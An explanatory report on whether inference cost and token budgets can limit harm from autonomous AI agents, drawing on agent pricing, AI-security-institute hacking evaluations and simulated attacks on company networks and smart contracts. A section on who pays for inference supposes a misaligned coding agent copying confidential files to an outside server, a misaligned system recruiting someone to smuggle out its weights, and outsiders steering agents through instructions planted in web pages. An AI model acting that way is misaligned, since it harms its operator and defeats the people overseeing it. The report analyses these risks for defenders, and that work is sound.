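# Can Inference Cost Serve as a Security Control Against Autonomous AI Agents?

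## How could the cost of running an AI agent limit the harm it does?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, picks an action such as searching a folder or running a program, and receives the result. It repeats this without a person directing each step, until the job is done or something stops it. The company or person running the agent is its operator. Each turn of the loop requires inference, which means running an already trained model to produce output. Inference uses expensive chips and electricity, which the operator normally pays for.

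An AI agent presumably needs many steps to do serious harm, each step costs money, and the money eventually runs out. If this reasoning holds, inference cost could work as a security control, meaning a measure that prevents, limits or reveals harm. Whether it does depends largely on how large the bill is and who receives it.

### What fifty steps cost

Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models. Agents have greatly increased token use. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many different models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

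*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Fresh input costs less. Cached input costs the least because the provider can store the result of processing a stretch of text and reuse it when the model reads that text again (a cache read). Some providers also charge a little extra to store the text (a cache write). For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for long-running agents, a million tokens cost $20 as output, $4 as fresh input, $5 as a cache write that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 as a cache read, which is a hundredth of the output price.

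The cheap tokens, which the model rereads, matter most to an agent's cost because a model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the program around it sends the whole history again at every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 real sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, from 43 developers. In the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of history, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. Rereading made up 59.5 percent of the cost and writing 11.2 percent. Bai and colleagues found that coding with an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code.

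A small invented job shows how the total builds up. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. Over *T* steps, with a starting prompt of *s* tokens and growth of *g* tokens a step, the input adds up to

*sT* + *gT*(*T* − 1)/2

which for 50 steps is 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3.45 million tokens. Only 118,000 of those tokens are distinct text; the model reads each one about 29 times on average. At Opus 5.5's prices, and if no step keeps the next one waiting beyond the five minutes, the bill looks like this:

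| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| History reread from the cache | 3,332,000 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| New text written to the cache | 118,000 | $5.00 | $0.59 |
| Output | 25,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 3,475,000 | | $1.76 |

Without caching, the same job would cost $14.30, so caching saves 88 percent. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar saving for a company whose agents sent about 480,000 tokens with every request, 99.3 percent of them from the cache. Because of the squared term in the formula, cost also grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling a job from 50 steps to 100 multiplies its cost by two and a half, to $4.43.

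Real jobs of this length can cost several times more or much less. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 72 game-programming tasks. Claude Opus 5, an older and more expensive model than Opus 5.5, averaged 52.5 steps per task. It reread 5.1 million tokens, read 280,000 new ones and wrote 74,000, at a cost of about $6.16 per task. The same tokens would cost about $3.90 at Opus 5.5's prices. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 50.4 steps and cost about 27 cents per task. It solved 41.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 52.8 percent for Opus 5.

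Even with the same model, the cost of a job can vary widely. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same job on the same model cost $0.08 through one agent program and $1.86 through another, mostly because the provider's cache served nearly all of the first program's input and hardly any of the second's. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, and that every model they asked to predict its own token use underestimated it. A defender who relies on inference cost should therefore plan for the low end of the range, since a competent attacker will find the cheap configuration.

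A 50-step attack costs only a few dollars, so price alone is unlikely to stop it. Cost matters more when an attack needs a great many runs. In describing a cost-control system called TokenOps, Microsoft calculates the number of model calls in a run as the length of the loop times the number of sub-agents working in parallel. The number of sub-agents can be large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable public model, describes tests in which the model coordinated more than a thousand. A thousand copies of the job above would cost about $1,760 on Opus 5.5, or about $2,850 on Fable 5.2 if cache writes carry the usual 25 percent surcharge. That would deter a petty thief, but a criminal group with a valuable target could easily afford it, as could a government.

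### A price barrier is not a token budget

People use "cost limit" to mean two different controls. With a price barrier, the only protection is that an attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker, or more than the attacker can pay. Nothing stops an attacker who is willing and able to pay. A token budget is a limit on the tokens an agent may use, set and enforced by whoever runs the agent. When the agent reaches the limit, its next call fails, however valuable that call would have been.

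A defender who relies on price to limit attacks does not control that price. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic cut what it charges for rereading already processed text by 75 percent, a change that was expected to make long-running agents cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At the prices of the model released that day, the cut lowers the cost of the 50-step job above from about $6.06 to $3.56, so any attack made up of such jobs became some 40 percent cheaper. A fixed dollar budget then allowed an agent more steps, while a budget of 3.5 million tokens would have allowed no more than before. An operator who wants to limit what an agent can do, rather than what it spends, therefore has a reason to set the budget in tokens.

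The two controls also fail differently. A price barrier fails if the defender has misjudged the attacker's purse or motives, which the defender can seldom observe. A token budget fails if the enforcement fails, and the operator can at least test that. Amazon's cloud division, in AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, advises customers to check the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards, and to keep the check outside the agent's own loop. Microsoft adds that the usual monthly cap on an account comes too late to stop a runaway, because the run that overspent has already ended by the time anyone tallies the month. (How well such limits hold up in practice is a subject of its own.)

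Two other settings resemble token budgets but don't cap the total tokens a run uses. The first is a limit on prompt size. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes the largest single prompt in a run from the total over all calls, and limiting the largest prompt doesn't limit the total. In the invented job, the largest prompt is 118,000 tokens and the total is 29 times that. The second is trimming, where the agent program drops old tool results to keep the history short. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled runs that a common form of trimming cut the cost by 19 to 36 percent when cached text had no discount, but raised it by 38 to 116 percent when cached text cost a tenth of the fresh price. Changing an early part of the prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it. The agents also tended to take more steps when information was missing.

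### Who pays, and who can say stop

Whether either control is available depends on who the adversary is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It separates them because the defence against misuse aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, while the defence against misalignment treats the AI as an untrusted insider. The same distinction applies to cost, except that the operator's intent is what matters for billing, so a misaligned agent here means one that pursues ends its operator did not intend.

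When a person directs an agent at a victim, for example to break into a company's network, the attacker is the operator. He pays for the inference, unless he has stolen access to someone else's account, and his only reason to set a token budget is to save money. The victim can't see or cap this spending. The provider that sells the inference can limit how fast an account uses tokens, or close the account. But it loses that power if the attacker downloads a model's parameters and runs the model on his own machines, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The only remaining price barrier is then the cost of hardware and electricity.

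Raising the price of inference does almost nothing to deter a misaligned agent that runs on its operator's account. Suppose a company's coding agent starts copying confidential files to an outside server in the middle of an ordinary task. The company pays for every token and the agent has no money to lose, so a higher price affects the agent only indirectly, if the company responds by giving it fewer tokens. The company can set a token budget, however, because it controls the account and wants the harm to stop. Microsoft keeps models out of the enforcement of its limits entirely, arguing that nobody should want "the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself."

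Some cases mix the two. An outsider can direct a company's agent by planting instructions in a web page it will read. The outsider pays nothing to run the agent, but the company still controls its budget. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its parameters. If that succeeded, the copy would run on someone else's hardware, and the original operator's budget would no longer limit it.

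### Four things a cost limit might do

Claims that cost "protects" against agents tend to run together several different effects:

- Deter: a fraudster abandons a scheme because the agent's bill would exceed what the victims are likely to hand over.
- Cap the damage: an agent begins deleting a company's records, and the run halts at three million tokens with most of the records intact.
- Delay: an agent near its daily limit gets slower service, so a break-in that would have taken an hour takes until morning, when the security staff are at their desks.
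- Reveal misuse: an account that normally spends $10 a day spends $1,000, and the alarm tells its owner that someone else is using it.

Deterrence works only on an adversary who pays for inference, but nobody has to enforce it. The other three can work on an agent that pays nothing, but someone must be able to cut off its calls, slow them down or check the account. AWS recommends cutoffs for individual runaway sessions, throttling for sustained heavy use, and alarms on spending.

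A spending limit has to be high enough for ordinary work. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median cost was $0.61, the mean $9.70, and the 99th percentile $178. To let 99 in 100 of those sessions finish under a single limit, an operator would have to allow $178 per session, enough for about a hundred of the hypothetical 50-step jobs. An alarm set lower would regularly go off for honest work. A spending limit also cannot distinguish good work from bad. Microsoft says its own system cannot tell whether the money bought a correct answer, and the same must be true of whether it bought a harmful one. An agent can leak a password in three steps and spend almost nothing.

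That suggests a test to apply to each harm separately. Let *C* be the inference cost of causing the harm, including failed attempts. Let *V* be what the harm is worth to the adversary, and *W* the most the adversary can pay. A price barrier holds when *C* is greater than the smaller of *V* and *W*. For a misaligned agent spending its operator's money, the barrier holds when *C* is greater than what remains of the operator's budget, which must be at least large enough for the honest job. One can try to measure or at least bound each of these quantities, and they will differ enormously between a phishing message and a months-long intrusion.

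## How much more can an agent do with a larger token budget?

The inference cost of causing a harm, *C* in the test above, depends on how an agent's chance of success grows with the number of tokens it uses. If agents either succeeded early or never succeeded, extra spending would help an attacker little, and a generous token budget would prevent almost nothing. If the chance of success keeps rising with token use, an attacker who spends more can do meaningfully more, and a budget limits the harm they can cause.

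Until late 2025, longer hacking runs mostly just cost more, because models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. Newer models benefit more from longer runs.

### Each doubling adds about the same gain

Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports an experiment that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested agents on some of its own unpublished hacking tasks, with far higher limits than such tests usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns of the loop. No model could hold that much history in one prompt, so the agent programs used compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary.

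The newest models, from November 2025, benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the same increase in the same type of agent program, so the difference probably comes from the models. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate any one success rate precisely.

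Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. For a budget of *B* tokens,

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI offers the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase takes 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Going from 2 million to 4 million tokens buys 5.4 points for 2 million tokens. Going from 50 million to 100 million buys the same 5.4 points for 50 million. A success rate of 50 percent would take some 650 million tokens, if the line held that far.

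By the same arithmetic, trimming an agent's token budget does little to make it safer. Halving a budget of 50 million tokens lowers the success rate only from 30 percent to about 25 percent. To bring the rate back down to 5 percent, the operator has to cut the budget to 2 million tokens, a twenty-fifth of the original.

### A cap removes the hardest tasks first

The smooth line is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task rises more abruptly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The model's success rate on that task therefore stays near zero until the budget reaches a certain size, then climbs steeply. The average rises steadily when tasks need very different budgets, because each increase lets the model complete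 a few more of them.

The time a skilled person needs for a task predicts fairly well the fewest tokens an agent needs to complete it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, plotted these two quantities for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from the research non-profit METR. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. Wasteful runs can't explain this pattern, because the paper used only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task.

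A token cap therefore makes an agent fail outright at the longest tasks but still allows a full attempt at short ones. This helps a defender who worries about long intrusions, but it does nothing to prevent harms that take three steps, such as leaking a password.

The number of tokens needed for a given task can also fall as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. A year earlier, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, fewer than the invented 50-step job used, blocked tasks of this length. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within that limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within the limit and the sixth on every attempt without it.

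In mathematics, token use appears to rise even more slowly with difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4. At that rate, a problem that takes strong human solvers ten times as long would take the model only 4.4 times as many tokens. However, the fit excludes the problems that were hardest for the model, those it solved less than half the time.

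Small test budgets also hide how fast agents are improving. AISI tracks the length of hacking task, in human time, that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. For the best models in its July analysis, this length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the preceding year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. For a sense of scale, AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, and growth 60 percent faster than that would double it in about 2.9. (What budget a tester should choose before calling a model safe is a question for later.)

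### A simulated break-in

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test the whole sequence of skills that a real intrusion requires. The attack crosses four subnetworks and about 20 machines in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, though it estimated 14 in its first paper on the network.

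*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, without reaching a plateau. That gain required only more tokens and no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. Even so, the best single run stopped at 22 steps.

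The first complete solve came within weeks, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. By July the list included Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the institute and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 alongside its strongest competitors. These are the results with up to 100 million tokens per run:

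| Reported | Model | Complete solves | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | not given | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The two best models in the July comparison completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's analysis from the same month, no model had completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A firm cap of 25 million tokens per attack would so far have prevented every complete takeover, although an agent might still have done a lot of damage before reaching the cap.

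The Last Ones is easier than a real company network in several ways. The agent starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in, and the designers built in a route to full control. No defenders respond, no defensive software runs, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The missing alarms may matter most for token budgets, because an agent with 100 million tokens can keep trying things for hours without being stopped. On a defended network, detection could end the attempt long before the tokens ran out.

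AISI has since removed the planted route. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, also has stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start. Still, the difference between the earlier and later models suggests that an attacker's choice of model can matter more than the size of the budget.

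### Extra tokens help most where the agent can check its work

Hacking turns out to be unusually responsive to spending. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks from other fields, with budgets well beyond the usual ones. The models could submit an answer, carry on working and submit again. These were the average gains from the larger budget:

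| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
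| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks appear to improve little with more tokens, partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's July analysis found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. HealthBench is the real exception, since using about 600 times as many tokens barely improved performance. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

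Feedback may explain why extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 when the models weren't told. A hacker gets this kind of feedback immediately, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. A fraudster who emails a victim may wait days for a reply and learn little from silence, so I expect extra tokens to help him less.

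*AutoDataBench* (2026) shows that more time for trial and error can help agents in a task unrelated to hacking. Agents had to write exercises of the right difficulty for another AI model, and they could find that difficulty only by running the model and adjusting the exercises. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per exercise and 0.541 with 180 minutes.

Extra time can also make up for a poor agent program. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raised the time limits on TerminalBench by up to 32 times. At the normal limit, OpenAI's models scored far higher in Codex than in another program, Terminus-2, but the longer limits closed most of the gap. An attacker with a worse program may therefore do nearly as well as a better-equipped one by letting it run longer.

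Extra spending may help defenders less than attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as their budgets rose. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and the highest-scoring run cost less than many others. This is weak evidence of an imbalance because it comes from only one benchmark on each side.

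### Weaker models stall however much they spend

According to The Decoder's account of AISI's chart, GPT-4o's progress on The Last Ones flattened early, while the newest models climbed steeply past a million tokens. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Its progress over the first few million tokens suggested that it would get much further.

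A circuit-design benchmark shows a similar gap. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million and scored 0.48.

Many runs end before using up their token budget because the model stops producing new answers. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, between 92 and 100 percent of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of runs exhausted their budget.

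An attacker who can get only a weak model can't overcome its lack of ability on a hard target by spending more on tokens. The next model release can remove that limit, though. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but it stalled on a range that Kimi K3 had completed by late July.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that returns to larger token budgets flatten even for the best models. He averaged the scores of the ten best models at each level of token use, for each half-year of releases. These averages flattened in every period, although newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. He also found that using more tokens can replace only some of the computation used in training. On a set of difficult science questions, one model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that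 a model trained with ten times the computation reached with 111,300 tokens.

This is good evidence about answering questions but weaker evidence about break-ins. Most of his benchmarks are question sets, like HealthBench, that give a model little chance to test its work. His curves also connect results from different models at different budgets, instead of following one model as its budget grows.

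In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) draws agents' returns to spending as flattening sooner than humans' do. It considers this accurate for most tasks today, though this could change.

### Cost per success falls and then rises

An attacker cares less about the price of a run than about the price of a result. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every run uses its full budget, the cost in tokens is the budget divided by the success rate. Applied to AISI's example of a model that goes from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, this gives:

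| Budget per run (tokens) | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5.0% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 167 million |
| 100 million | 35.4% | 283 million |

Cost per success is high for very short runs because nearly all of them end before the agent makes useful progress, and for very long runs because most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it can't solve. The lowest cost per success here comes at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens, because the minimum on a logarithmic curve is always at *e* (about 2.7) times the budget at which success first rises above zero. Successful runs stop early, so the true costs at large budgets would be somewhat lower. AISI and Irregular also found that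 cost per success fell and then rose in their own data on difficult tasks.

The low point matters most for an attacker with no particular target, who can run three-million-token attempts against many companies and move on whenever one fails. An attacker who wants a particular company's files can't move on, so if the target is hard he has to pay much more for a long run. A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore hinder only the attacker with a particular target. Even the long runs were affordable in AISI's experiment, at around $10 on average for the full allowance, though the cost of a whole attack is a separate question.

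### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three solves in ten attempts, or *p* = 0.3. At that rate, if attempts are independent, three give a 66 percent chance of at least one success, eight give 94 percent, and nine give 96 percent. Nine runs would use at most 900 million tokens. An attacker who can afford to repeat the attack is therefore close to certain to succeed, even with a low success rate per attempt.

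But ten runs are a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and at 7 percent, the chance of at least one success in nine attempts is only 48 percent.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble. A 30 percent success rate across many targets can arise in very different ways:

| Where the 30 percent comes from | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 9 attempts |
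|---|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance on every target, every time | 30% | 66% | 96% |
| A 60% chance on half the targets, none on the rest | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| Certain success on 30% of targets, none on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the lower two rows the failures are correlated, meaning that an agent that fails once on a target is likely to fail there again for the same reason. Real results are closer to those rows. On FrontierMath, the models McFadyen and colleagues tested solved roughly 51 percent of problems with a million tokens. Ten independent attempts at that rate should succeed 99.9 percent of the time, but ten actual runs of a million tokens each together solved only 65 percent of problems. A single run of ten million tokens solved 62.5 percent, so splitting the same number of tokens into ten runs added less than three percentage points. The newest models did slightly worse with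 ten short runs than with one long one.

Jorgensen and colleagues' finding about thresholds helps explain why restarts can't always replace a long run. If a task reliably takes about 20 million tokens, ten separate runs of 2 million tokens each will almost never complete it.

Defenders can also limit repeated attempts by detecting them and shutting the attacker out. Suppose the security team has a one-in-five chance of noticing each failed attempt and blocking the attacker for good. An attacker with unlimited tokens and a *p* = 0.3 chance of success per attempt would always succeed eventually without this risk, but succeeds only 68 percent of the time with it. If the team catches half of the failed attempts, the attacker succeeds 46 percent of the time. None of AISI's runs on The Last Ones could be ended by detection in this way.

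Attempts on a real network may also build on earlier ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that exploited the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system, saving time and money. A failed run might leave behind a working password or an open connection that the next run could start from. A token limit that resets with every run offers little protection against an attack that progresses across runs.

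## What does an attack by an agent cost, and what does it earn?

An attacker cares about cost per success only in relation to what a success is worth, and tokens are only part of the cost. For one attempt, let *p* be the probability of success, *V* the attacker's gain from a success, *c* the inference bill, and *k* the other costs, such as buying stolen passwords or paying people. Let *q* be the probability that the attempt exposes the attacker to the police, and *F* what that would cost him. On average, an attack pays when

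*pV* > *c* + *k* + *qF*

If *k* and *qF* are zero, the condition reduces to *V* > *c*/*p*, where *c*/*p* is the inference cost per success. A higher token price raises only *c*, so it deters an attacker only if *c* is already a large share of the expected gain, *pV*.

### A mass attack that barely broke even

The best-documented mass attack was a simulated one on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money without anyone's approval. Their code and balances are public, so a researcher can attack a private copy of the blockchain and measure how much a real thief would have taken.

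In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, ran GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. The average run cost $1.22 and the whole search cost $3,476. The agent found two contracts from which it could steal a total of $3,694.

The probability of success was therefore 0.07 percent and the average gain per success was $1,847, so the expected gain per contract was $1.30. That left a profit of 8 cents per contract, or $218 in all. A 6 percent rise in the price of inference would have eliminated that profit, as would counting a day of the attacker's own time as a cost.

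Two finds are too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to three and a half times the observed one. Earnings also depended on timing. The more valuable flaw would have yielded about $2,500 in October but nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. Nearly all the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so a better filter would have increased the profit. If the attacker could have skipped half the list without losing either find, the profit would have risen to about $1,950.

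In other respects, the simulation made the attack easier than it would be in reality. The agent started with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, which a real thief would have to own or borrow. The agent also had no rivals, although a real attacker used one of the two flaws four days later and took about $1,000.

Other smart-contract results look far more lucrative because the researchers started with contracts that someone had already robbed. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 such cases, at $2.39 per case. That is about $120,000 for every dollar of inference, compared with $1.06 in the search of unselected contracts. A thief has no list of contracts known to be flawed and spends most of his money searching for them. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues declined to calculate a profit from their own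 set of 405 previously robbed contracts.

### Why estimates for the same simulated attack run from $12,500 to $1.19

Long intrusions are harder to price. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026) put the cost at $12,500 per attempt. Three months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run of the same length (100 million tokens) at roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

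In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley (2026) traces the gap to Breunig's arithmetic. Breunig priced all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, Mythos Preview's list price for output. But most of an agent's tokens are input, which was listed at $25 per million.

The two figures are also for different models. Opus cost a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so 100 million output tokens would have cost $2,500 on Opus. AISI's $85 is about a twenty-ninth of that, or 85 cents per million tokens. This is well below Opus's price of $5 per million for fresh input, so most of the tokens must have been cheap cache reads.

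None of the runs with a published price finished the range, so $85 is the price of a failed attack. AISI has published no price for a successful one. Mythos Preview's list price is five times that of Opus, so Crosley multiplies the Opus figure by five and estimates a few hundred dollars per Mythos Preview run. The multiplication gives $425, which would be about $1,400 per success at the model's initial success rate of three in ten.

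The cheapest run also made the least progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the open-weight models saved money. On the tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. On the tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 and GLM cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ.

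Crosley also reports the costs of two successful sessions. In AISI's April report on GPT-5.5, the model solved a reverse-engineering challenge in about ten minutes for $1.73, while an expert had needed roughly 12 hours. In Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash the public details of a security fix for the Chrome browser, and the model built a working attack on the unfixed version in eight hours for $20.40.

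All About Industries lists GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the Chrome session used at least 41 million tokens. It also took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $33, more than the inference. Each price covers a single successful session and excludes any failed attempts.

### A targeted attack can absorb much higher prices

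Suppose that breaking into a particular company is worth $100,000 to an attacker, that one run costs $425, and that it succeeds 30 percent of the time. The gain is invented, and the other two numbers come from Mythos Preview's results and Crosley's method. Here is how this attack compares with the search of 2,849 contracts:

| | Mass attack on contracts | Invented targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.07% | 30% |
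| Gain from a success | $1,847 | $100,000 |
| Expected gain per attempt | $1.30 | $30,000 |
| Inference per attempt | $1.22 | $425 |
| Left to cover all other costs | $0.08 | $29,575 |
| Rise in token price that removes the profit | 6% | about 70-fold |

The attack with the larger inference bill is much harder to deter by raising prices. No provider would raise prices 70-fold to stop attackers, because its honest customers would leave first.

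The probability of success matters far more here. The 30 percent success rate comes from an undefended range. If a well-defended company reduced it to 1 percent, the expected gain would fall to $1,000, leaving $575 after token costs to cover everything else. Below about 0.4 percent, inference alone would cost more than the expected gain. A price barrier can therefore protect a valuable target only if other defences have already made success rare.

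### Must defenders outspend attackers?

Breunig's $12,500 figure was far too high, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The best models kept making progress up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. He reasoned that if more tokens always lead to more exploits, a defender has to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He likened this to the proof of work behind cryptocurrencies, where success depends on the amount of computation. He expects software teams to add a hardening phase, in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out.

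Breunig also argues that cheaper tokens won't end this race, because the value of an exploit determines what attackers will spend. The logarithmic curve from AISI's tests supports him. Suppose *B* tokens at a price of *r* each give a success rate of *a* + *b* log₂ *B*. The expected profit, leaving out other costs, is

(*a* + *b* log₂ *B*)*V* − *rB*

The attacker should keep buying tokens until the next one costs as much as it adds to the expected gain, which happens when *bV*/(*B* ln 2) = *r*. Rearranging gives his best total spend:

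*rB* = *bV*/ln 2

The attacker's most profitable spend does not depend on the token price. In AISI's example, each doubling of tokens adds about 5.4 percentage points to the chance of success, so the attacker does best to spend about 7.8 percent of the target's value, or $7,800 on a $100,000 target. A tenfold price cut leaves that bill unchanged and raises the chance of success by 18 points. The exact figures deserve little trust, because they extrapolate far beyond the 50 million tokens in AISI's example and the chance of success cannot rise past 100 percent.

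Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, replied within days that proof of work is the wrong analogy. In proof of work, anyone who keeps computing will eventually find a valid answer. Repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually run out of new paths to explore, and then the model's intelligence sets the limit. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that does harm only when several small errors combine. He says a weak model may flag one of the errors but will never work out how they fit together, however long it runs. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide who wins.

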